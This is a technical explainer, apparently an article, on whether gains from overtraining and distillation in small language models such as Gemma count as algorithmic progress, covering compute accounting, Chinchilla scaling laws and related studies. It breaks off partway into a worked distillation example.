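# Distillation and overtraining in small language models, and whether their gains count as algorithmic progress

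## How training efficiency is measured in language models

A language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time. It uses computing power when a developer trains it and again each time someone runs it. Training efficiency is the capability a developer gets for the computing power used in training. It has risen fast enough that small models now do what only far larger ones could do a year or two earlier, and two practices explain much of the change. In overtraining, developers train a small model on more text than would make sense if they were only trying to use training compute efficiently. In distillation, they train it on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. It is hard to tell whether such gains are progress in methods, or partly a result of which computing is counted, without being clear about what the usual metrics measure.

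Google's downloadable Gemma models are a convenient example. Gemma 3 27B, released in March 2025, has 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Its successors were out by April 2026, and the smallest, Gemma 4 E2B, uses 2.3 billion. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) says that E2B "roughly matches" the older model with a tenth of the parameters. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, E2B scores 43.4 and Gemma 3 27B scores 42.4. E2B is well ahead on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition (37.5 to 20.8) and behind on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge (60.0 to 67.6). Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests, gave E2B 15 points on its Intelligence Index in April and the older model 10.

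E2B matched Gemma 3 on those three benchmarks using a thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Gemma 3 has no such mode. The team tested both models on long documents without thinking, and the results were mixed. E2B scored higher on one retrieval test at 128,000 tokens (70.4 to 66.0) but much lower on GraphWalks (4.1 to 32.8). E2B's "effective" count of 2.3 billion parameters also somewhat understates its size. The model has 5 billion in all, and the effective count leaves out large lookup tables that take up memory but need almost no arithmetic. Still, E2B came out thirteen months after Gemma 3 and does about as well on many tests at between a fifth and a twelfth of the size, depending on which parameter count is used.

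### Parameters, tokens and operations

Models read and write tokens, which are common runs of characters, often shorter than a word. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the example of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the text, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5%. Lower loss generally goes with better benchmark scores, though not in any fixed proportion.

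A FLOP is one floating-point operation, an addition or a multiplication. To process a token, a dense model (one that uses all its parameters every time) puts each parameter through roughly one multiplication and one addition. Inference compute, the cost of running the model, is therefore about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters. Training needs the same forward pass and then a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and costs about twice as much again. That makes 6N per token, and for a training set of D tokens:

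training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The rule leaves out some of the compute needed to process long texts. In a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token, N must be the number of active parameters. The rule is accurate enough for comparing models that differ by a factor of ten.

Outsiders can't calculate E2B's training compute, because the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* lists the chips but not the number of tokens or the running time. Gemma 3 27B was trained on 14 trillion tokens, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), so its training compute was about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To use that much in pre-training (the long first stage, on general text), E2B would have needed about 160 trillion tokens, nearly twelve times as many. That is implausible, so E2B almost certainly used much less compute, but nobody outside Google can say by what factor.

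Training compute can be calculated for the previous generation, Gemma 3. The Gemma Team trained Gemma 3 4B on 4 trillion tokens and calls the finished model "competitive with" Gemma 2 27B, a model from mid-2024. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 27B was trained on 13 trillion tokens. The smaller model therefore took 6 × 4 billion × 4 trillion = 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, and the larger took 6 × 27 billion × 13 trillion = 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 22 times as much. The table compares these models, with compute from the two rules and scores from the Gemma reports.

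| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Inference compute per token (FLOP) | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 27 billion | 13 trillion | 480 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 54 billion | 56.9 | 34.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 4 trillion | 1,000 | 9.6 × 10²² | 8 billion | 43.6 | 30.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 520 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 54 billion | 67.5 | 42.4 |
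| Gemma 4 E2B (thinking) | 2.3 billion effective | not stated | unknown | unknown | 4.6 billion | 60.0 | 43.4 |

Calling Gemma 3 4B "competitive" is generous. It wins three of the nine tests on which the Gemma Team reports scores for both models and loses the other six. Two of the wins are in mathematics, by wide margins, and the third is on sticking to a source document.

Inference compute per token depends only on model size, so Gemma 3 4B uses about a seventh as much per token as Gemma 2 27B. The compute for a whole answer also depends on the number of tokens in it. Gemma 3 27B uses nearly twelve times as much compute per token as E2B, but a reasoning trace that made E2B's answers twelve times as long would cancel that saving.

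### The compute-optimal ratio

Training compute is about 6ND, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade model size (N) against the number of training tokens (D). A very large model trains on too little text to make use of its size, while a very small one lacks the capacity to learn all it could from its text. Loss is lowest at a point between these extremes, and training there is called compute-optimal. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study put this point at about 20 tokens per parameter.

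That finding made training more efficient, because developers had until then been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. In a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, Anson Ho lists correcting this imbalance as one of two changes that account for most of the measured efficiency gains between an older kind of network and today's language models.

All the Gemma models with known token counts are far above the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Gemma 3 4B had 1,000 tokens per parameter, fifty times that ratio. With the same 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, the team could have trained a model of 28 billion parameters, about the size of Gemma 2 27B, on about 570 billion tokens. They instead trained a model a seventh as large, which fits on a laptop. Going by the Chinchilla ratio, overtraining a small model in this way yields less capability per training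 FLOP, but the model takes less compute to run. Gemma 2 27B had 480 tokens per parameter, so it was less overtrained than Gemma 3 4B. The extra overtraining therefore doesn't explain how Gemma 3 4B comes close to Gemma 2 27B with 1/22 of the training compute.

### Algorithmic progress as a shift of the curve

Plotting capability against training compute for the models that a given set of methods can produce gives a rising curve. Better methods shift the curve to the left, so that the same capability needs less compute, and the size of the shift is the efficiency gain. Algorithmic progress usually means this leftward shift over time. The shift can also be read upwards, as more capability for the same compute. Epoch AI gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that does much better than GPT-3 on a knowledge test although the two took the same training compute. Ho prefers the term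 "software progress" because better training data, which is not an algorithm, also shifts the curve.

The method for measuring gains in training efficiency comes from image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained newer image classifiers until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, and counted the operations each needed. AlexNet had needed 90 passes through the training images. EfficientNet-b0, the most efficient of the later designs, needed 4, with about half the arithmetic per image. Together, these savings reduced the training computation by a factor of 44.

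An efficiency factor measured this way depends a good deal on the chosen performance threshold. AlexNet got within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 passes over the training data, and Hernandez and Brown point out that if its developers had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* also criticizes the general approach for being sensitive to the choice of benchmark and threshold. The problem is worse for language models because they do so many different things. Gemma 3 4B beats Gemma 2 27B's score on the MATH benchmark by 20 points with 1/22 of the compute, but it doesn't reach the larger model's score on MMLU-Pro, so there is no gain to report on that benchmark. The Gemma Team also warns that test questions may have leaked into the training data despite its filtering, which would inflate scores without any improvement in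 method.

Hernandez and Brown used their efficiency factor to define effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain over a reference method

If a new method needs a quarter of the compute that the old one did, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with the new method has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The baseline is a hypothetical in which the older models are scaled up until they match today's capabilities, with more compute, more parameters, enough extra data to avoid overfitting and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". The efficiency gain is the ratio of the compute this would have taken to the compute today's models use.

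Researchers train a series of small models with the old method, fit a curve of performance against compute and extrapolate, because training a large one would be very expensive and produce a poor model. This assumes that the efficiency gain is the same at every scale, which may not be true. In experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that Epoch AI reports, the Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. When a new method makes the curve steeper as well as moving it left, the gain changes with scale, so an efficiency figure means little unless one knows the amount of compute at which it was measured.

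### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the rate at which the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. For example, later models matched AlexNet's accuracy and Gemma 3 27B's scores with less training compute. Catch-up progress affects how soon a capability spreads to developers with small budgets, and it is fairly easy to measure from release dates, scores and estimates of training compute.

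Frontier progress is the increase, due to better methods, in the best capability achievable with a given budget. It affects how far the leading developers will get, and effective compute is meant to measure it. It is hard to observe because measuring it requires comparing new methods with old ones at a scale where nobody ran the old ones.

Catch-up is probably the faster of the two, for several reasons. Once a strong model exists, developers can use it to generate training data for smaller models or as their teacher. Its existence also proves that the capability is achievable, and the methods behind it tend to spread. Finally, the first developer to reach a capability may have used far more compute than necessary, so a follower's competent but ordinary training run can look like a breakthrough in efficiency.

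Hernandez and Brown argue that a catch-up series can understate progress, because it begins only when somebody first reaches the capability and so misses the improvements that made this possible. They suggest that a 2013 Atari-playing system, simply scaled up, could have needed at least a thousand times AlphaGo's compute to play Go at AlphaGo's level. A series that starts with AlphaGo would miss that saving. For the same reason, they thought their own factor of 44 probably understated progress in image recognition, perhaps by a lot. The thousandfold figure is a guess, but they seem right that the series leaves out earlier progress.

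Distillation affects the two measures differently. Epoch AI gives the example of a developer whose largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP. By distilling from that model, the developer can train smaller models to a given capability level with less compute, so the curve moves left. But spending another 10²⁵ FLOP this way doesn't reach a higher level than before, whereas a real gain in effective compute should. Distillation saves compute only below the level of a teacher that someone has already trained.

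### What a training-compute figure covers

A reported training compute figure, such as 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, normally covers only the model's final training run. It leaves out failed runs, small experiments and searches for good settings. Hernandez and Brown list this among the limits of their study, and note that automated searches for better designs, which helped produce EfficientNet, widen the gap between the compute used in the final run and the total used in development. Estimates for language models often also leave out post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant.

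Counting only the final training run is practical because outsiders can calculate its compute, 6ND, from published figures but can't calculate the compute used for research. Leaving out this undisclosed compute wouldn't distort comparisons between models if it were roughly the same proportion of the final run for every developer.

That excuse is weaker for distilled models. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* states that all the Gemma 3 models learned from a teacher, and the figure of 9.6 × 10²² FLOP for Gemma 3 4B excludes the compute used to train and run that teacher. Ho observes that analysts who use such understated figures to measure progress will find a big efficiency gain. How much of the teacher's compute, if any, should count toward the student's total, and how much of a saving like the 22-fold one would remain after counting it?

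## What training past the compute-optimal point costs and buys

Gemma 3 4B was distilled from a teacher model and trained far past the compute-optimal point. The effect of the extra training is easier to estimate than the effect of distillation because it involves no second model. A formula from the Chinchilla study gives a first estimate, and several groups have since tested the formula by heavily overtraining models.

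### The loss formula

The Chinchilla researchers trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the compute-optimal ratio in three ways, one of which was to fit a formula for the loss at the end of pre-training:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters on the right are positive constants that depend on the text and the network's design. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. A/N^a is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss added by the limited amount of text.

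The constants that the study published turned out to fit its own data badly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colors of the points on one of the study's charts, and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that the study had rounded its constants enough to bias the predictions. The original constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although the study's other two methods gave about 20 and the researchers trained Chinchilla itself at 20. The refitted formula also gives about 20:

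L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports the Chinchilla study's guidance on the compute-optimal point, after testing how much the study's results depend on details of its method.

If a developer fixes the size at 8 billion parameters and keeps adding text, the size term stays at 0.173 and the text term shrinks by 22% with each doubling of the tokens. At 160 billion tokens (20 per parameter), the text term is 0.166, and doubling the tokens lowers the loss by 0.037. At 15 trillion tokens, the text term is 0.032, and doubling the tokens lowers the loss by only 0.007, although it takes 94 times as much extra text. Doubling the parameters instead would use the same extra compute and lower the loss by 0.037, about five times as much. With unlimited text, the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model would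 approach 1.990.

### An 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens

Meta's Llama 3 8B has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 tokens per parameter. Training at this scale takes 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The refitted formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.173 + 0.032 = 2.022.

A compute-optimal model could reach the same loss with much less training compute. At the compute-optimal point, 1% more parameters and 1% more text lower the loss by the same amount, since otherwise the developer could do better by moving compute from one to the other. The two reductions are equal when a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b. The exponents a and b are almost the same, so the size term, A/N^a, and the text term, B/D^b, must also be almost equal. For a loss of 2.022, these terms are 0.105 and 0.100, which means 33.8 billion parameters and 645 billion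 tokens. Training that model takes 1.31 × 10²³ FLOP.

The 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes 5.5 times as much compute to train as its 33.8-billion-parameter compute-optimal equivalent, but 4.2 times less compute per token to run. The extra training takes 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Each token served saves 2 × (33.8 − 8) billion FLOP, or about 52 billion, so the savings equal the extra training compute after about 11.4 trillion tokens.

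Overtraining lowers capability per training FLOP but raises capability per parameter and per inference FLOP. With 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, the developer could have trained a compute-optimal model of 81 billion parameters on about 1.5 trillion tokens. Its loss would be 1.968, which an 8-billion-parameter model couldn't reach on any amount of text.

Developers can also stop somewhere between the two. By the refitted formula, all the models in this table have a loss of 2.022.

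| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Inference compute per token (FLOP) | Training plus serving 11.4 trillion tokens (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.8 billion | 0.645 trillion | 19 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion | 9.0 × 10²³ |
| 16.9 billion | 1.6 trillion | 96 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 34 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| 13 billion | 2.8 trillion | 214 | 2.2 × 10²³ | 26 billion | 5.1 × 10²³ |
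| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 16 billion | 9.0 × 10²³ |

Moderate overtraining takes little extra compute. A model half the compute-optimal size needs only about 26% more training compute to reach the same performance. Shrinking the model further, from 17 billion parameters to 8 billion, multiplies the training compute by more than four, because the smaller model is approaching the best performance possible at its size.

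These figures extrapolate far beyond the Chinchilla runs. Fifteen trillion tokens is thirty times as many as the largest run used, and few if any of the runs went much beyond 100 tokens per parameter. Some of the figures also depend heavily on the fitted constants. With the original, badly fitted constants (unrounded), the compute-optimal equivalent is a model of 29 billion parameters trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, and the small model takes only 2.5 times as much compute to train as this one, instead of 5.5 times. The break-even point hardly changes, at 10 trillion tokens. The form of the equation may be a problem too. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a rival formula, and on one large set of runs the Chinchilla form had about twice the rival's error when extrapolated to more tokens.

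With that caution, the formula implies that Gemma 3 4B, at 1,000 tokens per parameter, used about 3.6 times the training compute that a compute-optimal model would have needed for the same loss. For Gemma 2 27B, at 480 tokens per parameter, the factor is about 2.5. The additional overtraining thus made the newer model about 1.4 times less efficient in its use of training compute. If Gemma 3 4B does match Gemma 2 27B, other causes must account for a roughly thirtyfold reduction in training compute, which is more than the apparent 22-fold reduction. Distillation and better data are two candidates.

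### Minimizing the cost over a model's lifetime

A developer who expects many users should minimize the cost of training and serving together. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out how to do this. The developer chooses a target loss and estimates how many tokens the model will process over its lifetime. The best model is the one that reaches the target loss with the smallest value of

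6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (served tokens)

If the model serves no tokens, the compute-optimal model is best. As the number of served tokens grows, the best model gets smaller and is trained for longer. No simple formula gives the best size and training length, so Sardana and colleagues find them numerically, using the original Chinchilla constants.

How much compute a developer saves by training a smaller model for longer depends on demand. A developer who would otherwise train a compute-optimal model of 13 billion parameters, and expects it to serve 2 trillion tokens, can save 17% of total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. To match the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model at a demand of 10 trillion tokens, the best choice has 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times as much training text, and saves 28%. When demand is well below the number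 of training tokens, a smaller model saves almost nothing. To match a compute-optimal 7-billion-parameter model that will serve 100 billion tokens, the best choice has 6 billion parameters and only 18% more training text.

The same method shows that the break-even point in the 8-billion-parameter example is a poor guide to which model to train. At 11.4 trillion served tokens, the 8-billion and 34-billion-parameter models use the same total compute, but a 13-billion-parameter model would use 43% less. By the refitted formula, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would be the way to reach a loss of 2.022 with the least total compute only if the developer expected to serve about 190 trillion tokens. If one counts only FLOP, overtraining to that degree is justified only for a model with a very large number of users.

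However, a FLOP costs more when serving than when training. During training, chips typically run at 40% to 60% of their maximum speed. When a model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, and the chips spend most of their time waiting for data from memory. Sardana and colleagues cite a case in which chips ran at only about 1% of their maximum speed. If a FLOP of serving costs fifty times as much as a FLOP of training, the break-even point in the example falls from 11.4 trillion tokens to about 230 billion, and the demand at which the 8-billion-parameter model becomes the best choice falls from 190 trillion to about 4 trillion. A factor of fifty is an upper bound on the correction, because chips process users' prompts about as efficiently as training text, and developers often serve models at lower numerical precision, which makes each operation cheaper.

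Sardana and colleagues include these effects in a second version of their method. They assume that the average request has 70 tokens of prompt and 215 of answer, and that chips run at 50% of their maximum speed in training and 1% when generating text. For 2 trillion tokens of demand, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model then costs 36% more to train and serve than the cheapest model of the same quality. In FLOP alone, the difference is 1.3%. Most of the savings from overtraining at this level of demand therefore come from the inefficiency of serving.

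The method requires a forecast of demand before training starts. It also assumes that demand depends only on quality, but a small model may attract more users because it answers faster. The FLOP counts are approximate too, and *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that the 6ND rule isn't justified for long contexts. Some developers overtrain simply because their model has to fit into the memory of a phone or a laptop, which rules out the 13-billion-parameter model.

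### Experiments at high token ratios

All of this assumes that small models keep improving when they train on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla runs couldn't show whether they do, so Sardana and colleagues trained 47 more models. These had 150 million to 6 billion parameters and trained on web text and code, with 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter and no repeated data.

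The loss kept falling as far as the experiments went. Errors also fell on tests of knowledge, common sense, reading, language and symbolic problems, and average scores closely followed the loss. But only the smallest model, with 150 million parameters, was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. Training for the 2.5-billion-parameter model stopped at 500, so the evidence at the most extreme ratios comes from a model about a fiftieth the size of the one in the worked example.

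Sardana and colleagues present these results as evidence against De Vries (2023), who suggested that a model with less than about 30% of the compute-optimal size could never match the compute-optimal model, however much text it was trained on. They saw no plateau and so found no support for such a limit. This isn't a very strong test, because a limit can exist without a plateau. In the Chinchilla formula, more text keeps lowering the loss by smaller and smaller amounts, but the size term stays fixed, so a model that is too small never catches up. With the refitted constants, this limit is at about 15% of the compute-optimal size. The 8-billion-parameter model is at 24%, so it can match the 34-billion-parameter model under the formula but not under De Vries's limit.

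The experiments suggest that the formula overestimates the benefit of extra text. Sardana and colleagues fitted it first to their runs with no more than 100 tokens per parameter, then to progressively larger sets, ending with all the runs. The estimate of the irreducible loss E was 0.17 with the short runs alone, which left much room for improvement, and 1.45 with all the runs. Models in the long runs kept learning, but more slowly than a formula fitted to short runs predicts. Even when fitted to all the runs, the formula didn't fit the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well.

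If the same is true of larger models, the 8-billion-parameter model in the example would have a loss somewhat above 2.022. Its compute-optimal equivalent would then have fewer than 34 billion parameters, so the small model would save less compute on each token served and would need more than 5.5 times as much compute to train. Successive models of about the same size have trained on more and more text, so anyone measuring progress who uses the Chinchilla formula to subtract the effect of that text will probably subtract too much and give too little credit to improvements in data quality and design.

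Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, asked whether developers can predict the result of an overtrained run from small experiments. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, using ratios from 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They also rewrote the Chinchilla formula in terms of training compute C and the token ratio M = D/N. If the exponents a and b are equal, and h is half their value, it becomes

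L = E + (p × M^h + q × M^−h) / C^h

where p and q are constants. The exponent on C doesn't depend on M. If one plots the part of the loss above E against compute on logarithmic axes, the models with a given token ratio should lie on a straight line, and lines for different ratios should be parallel. The measured losses followed this pattern.

Parallel lines mean that more compute helps an overtrained model at the same proportional rate as a compute-optimal one. But the line for overtrained models is higher, so a developer who trains at a fixed high ratio of tokens to parameters needs a roughly constant multiple of the compute-optimal amount to reach a given loss, whatever the scale. The refitted constants put this multiple at about 1.2 for 80 tokens per parameter and 2.7 for 640. Gadre and colleagues found that models with 10, 40 and 80 tokens per parameter all lay close to the compute-optimal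 frontier, which is consistent with the small multiple at 80.

Gadre and colleagues used small runs totaling 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, only one of them overtrained, to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. Their prediction was within 0.7%, although the model took 300 times as much compute as the small runs. With experiments that used more compute, they predicted the model's average error over 17 tests to within 3.6%. Individual tests were much harder to predict. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model, their prediction of the error on one common-sense test was off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training text. A developer can therefore predict an overtrained model's loss with some confidence but can't be sure which skills it will have. Gadre and colleagues didn't test models after post-training, and they left open how much of the benefit of overtraining would survive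 it.

### Fine-tuning

Some of the gain from overtraining may not survive fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialized dataset. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. They fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copies that had seen more text were always better. Afterward, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on standard tests. It performed at about the level of the copy trained on 1.5 trillion, so the second half of the pre-training compute brought almost no benefit after fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining", a strong term for a loss of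 2% or 3%.

They attribute the effect to models growing more sensitive to changes in their parameters as pre-training continues. To test this under more controlled conditions than a single published run offers, they trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters, performance fell more in the models that had trained for longer. The same happened when they fine-tuned the models with a fixed learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Early in pre-training, a model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, so training on more text still improves the fine-tuned model. Later, the sensitivity grows faster, and more text makes the fine-tuned model worse.

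They also prove that this can happen in a simple two-layer linear network. The network learns the features of its data one at a time, starting with the strongest. Each new feature improves predictions less than the last, but it also adds a direction in which noise can do damage. Eventually the expected damage exceeds the improvement. A developer can delay this point by fine-tuning more gently, but the model then learns less from the fine-tuning data. In the experiments with small language models, choosing the best learning rate for each task prevented the harm in some cases but not others.

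It is unclear how much this matters for models that people use. OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, which is well above the ratio for Gemma 3 4B and somewhat above the ratio for the 8-billion-parameter example. Springer and colleagues saw no decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, so the larger models may not have reached the point where the decline starts.

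Later work suggests that part of the problem comes from how developers train and fine-tune, and that they may be able to avoid it. Developers usually reduce the learning rate toward the end of pre-training. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the effect to this reduction, which leaves the model in a state where small parameter changes sharply raise the loss. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies pre-training without the reduction as a remedy, including on 1-billion-parameter models trained on 2 trillion tokens. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that overtraining did less damage when fine-tuning moved gradually from general text to instructions, or when the fine-tuning data included some of the original text.

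### Low-precision storage

Developers often shrink a finished model by quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. The model then needs less memory and usually runs faster. Small models for phones and laptops are obvious candidates for quantization, and they are also the models developers have the most reason to overtrain. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) found that quantization and overtraining don't combine well.

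They ran 465 pre-training runs, mostly with 30 to 220 million parameters and 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, and then quantized the results. For models trained at 16 bits, the loss added by quantization followed

added loss = K × (D^g / N^h) × e^(−P/c)

where P is the number of bits per parameter after quantization and K, g, h and c are positive constants. The exponents g and h came out about the same, so the damage grows roughly as a power of the number of tokens per parameter. It also grows exponentially as the number of bits falls. A possible reason is that a model trained on more text packs more information into each parameter, so that rounding the parameters destroys more of it.

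With this term added to the Chinchilla formula, more text lowers B/D^b by smaller and smaller amounts, while the damage from quantization keeps growing. At some point the damage grows faster than B/D^b falls, and further training makes the model worse once it is quantized. Kumar and colleagues observed this in their smallest models at the lowest precisions. In the others, extra text still helped after quantization, but less than it did before quantization. Models already trained at low precision lost less when quantized, so training this way is one way to reduce the damage.

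The experiments measured only loss, on very small models, and Kumar and colleagues describe the trends as suggestive. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) attributes the apparent effect of the amount of text mostly to the learning-rate settings that Kumar and colleagues used. In openly available models, quantization error jumped when the learning rate fell near the end of training, regardless of how much text the model had seen.

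If that is right, the way developers lower the learning rate causes much of the damage from both quantization and fine-tuning. That would make the harm from overtraining easier to reduce, since a training schedule is much easier to change than the size of a model. But a developer who keeps the learning rate high gives up some of the improvement that lowering it usually brings. Nobody seems to have shown yet that the fixes work for models with several billion parameters trained on thousands of tokens per parameter.

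### Sampling many answers

Sardana and colleagues count the compute used to serve a model and assume that users determine the number of tokens. A developer can also use inference compute to improve the answers, for example by having the model try each problem several times. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) take this into account when choosing a model, with one fixed compute budget for training and another for inference. A smaller model uses less compute per attempt, so it can make more attempts within the same inference budget.

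Roberts and colleagues measure success by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, this is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A small model that is right 5% of the time has a 75% chance of at least one correct answer in 27 attempts. With the same compute, a model with twelve times as many parameters can make only two attempts, so it needs to be right 50% of the time to do as well. Real gains are smaller than this suggests, because some questions are so hard for the small model that repeated attempts hardly help. One version of their calculation allows for this variation. Another adds a term G/k^c to the Chinchilla formula, so that extra attempts have their own diminishing returns. In both versions, the optimal model is far smaller and more overtrained than the Chinchilla ratio would suggest.

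They fitted these formulas to 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters, including 21 that they had overtrained for the purpose. On all eight tasks, the best overtrained model beat the best compute-optimal one when both had the same training and inference budgets. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, an overtrained model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9%, and a compute-optimal one with 455 million scored 27.3%. The smaller model had trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and was given 27 attempts, while the larger one was given two. On several other tasks, both models almost always failed. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, they scored 0.14% and 0.07%.

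The advantage persisted after fine-tuning on all three tasks tested, although the best token ratio fell somewhat, as one would expect from Springer and colleagues' results. On SciQ, another set of science questions, the best overtrained model scored 66.8% after one kind of fine-tuning, compared with 57.6% for the best compute-optimal model.

A high pass@k is useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt. A program can do this for code that comes with tests or for a formal proof. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no such check, and a right answer mixed in with 26 wrong ones is not much help. The calculations also extend to training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, about 400,000 times the compute of the largest run they are based on. The general argument seems sound to me at any scale, since attempts that take little compute are more useful when checking is easy, but the exact ratios for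 large models are guesswork.

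## How a small model learns from a larger one

Distillation may explain some of why Gemma 3 4B needed so much less training compute than Gemma 2 27B, but overtraining can't. In ordinary pre-training, the training program adjusts a model's parameters to make the token that came next in the text more probable. In distillation, a teacher model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point in the text, and the training program moves all the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Developers also use the word for several related methods, including training the student on text that the teacher wrote.

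Distillation got its name and standard method from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), who credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. Researchers at the time often averaged the predictions of many models, which was accurate but slow. Hinton and colleagues trained a single speech-recognition model on the averaged predictions of ten. It classified 60.8% of short stretches of sound correctly, compared with 61.1% for the ten together and 58.9% for a single model trained in the ordinary way. Kim and Rush (2016) applied the method to machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. In 2019, other developers distilled Google's language model BERT into the smaller DistilBERT, which became widely used.

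### The loss

Let p(a) be the teacher's probability for token a and q(a) the student's. If the token that actually came next is y, then

next-token loss = −log q(y)

distillation loss = −Σ p(a) × log q(a)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The next-token loss is the special case in which p gives y a probability of 1 and every other token 0. The distillation loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Even then it isn't zero, because the teacher is itself uncertain about the next token. The amount above this minimum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

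Hinton and colleagues added a temperature, τ. A model first computes a score z(a) for each token and then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(a) = exp(z(a)/τ) / Σ exp(z(b)/τ)

In normal use τ is 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so that unlikely tokens count for more. With p and q both computed at temperature τ, the full loss for the student is

student loss = (1 − λ) × next-token loss − λ × τ² × Σ p(a) × log q(a)

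The next-token part always uses a temperature of 1. The factor τ² compensates for the smaller adjustments that the distillation part produces at high temperatures. The weight λ sets the balance between the two parts.

High temperatures suited Hinton and colleagues' image classifiers, which often gave almost all the probability to one answer. Their classifier might give a handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. That difference shows which digits look alike, but at a temperature of 1 it hardly affects the loss. Text is much less predictable. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), a large study from Apple, found that language models learned best at a temperature of 1. When λ was above 0.5, its exact value barely affected the student's performance unless the teacher was weak, so the study used the teacher's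 probabilities alone (λ = 1).

### A four-word example

Suppose only four words could follow "He stirred some milk into his", and the next word in the training text is "tea". The student hasn't learned anything yet, so it gives each word the same probability. At a temperature of 1, a training step changes each word's score in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability. The probabilities in this table are invented.

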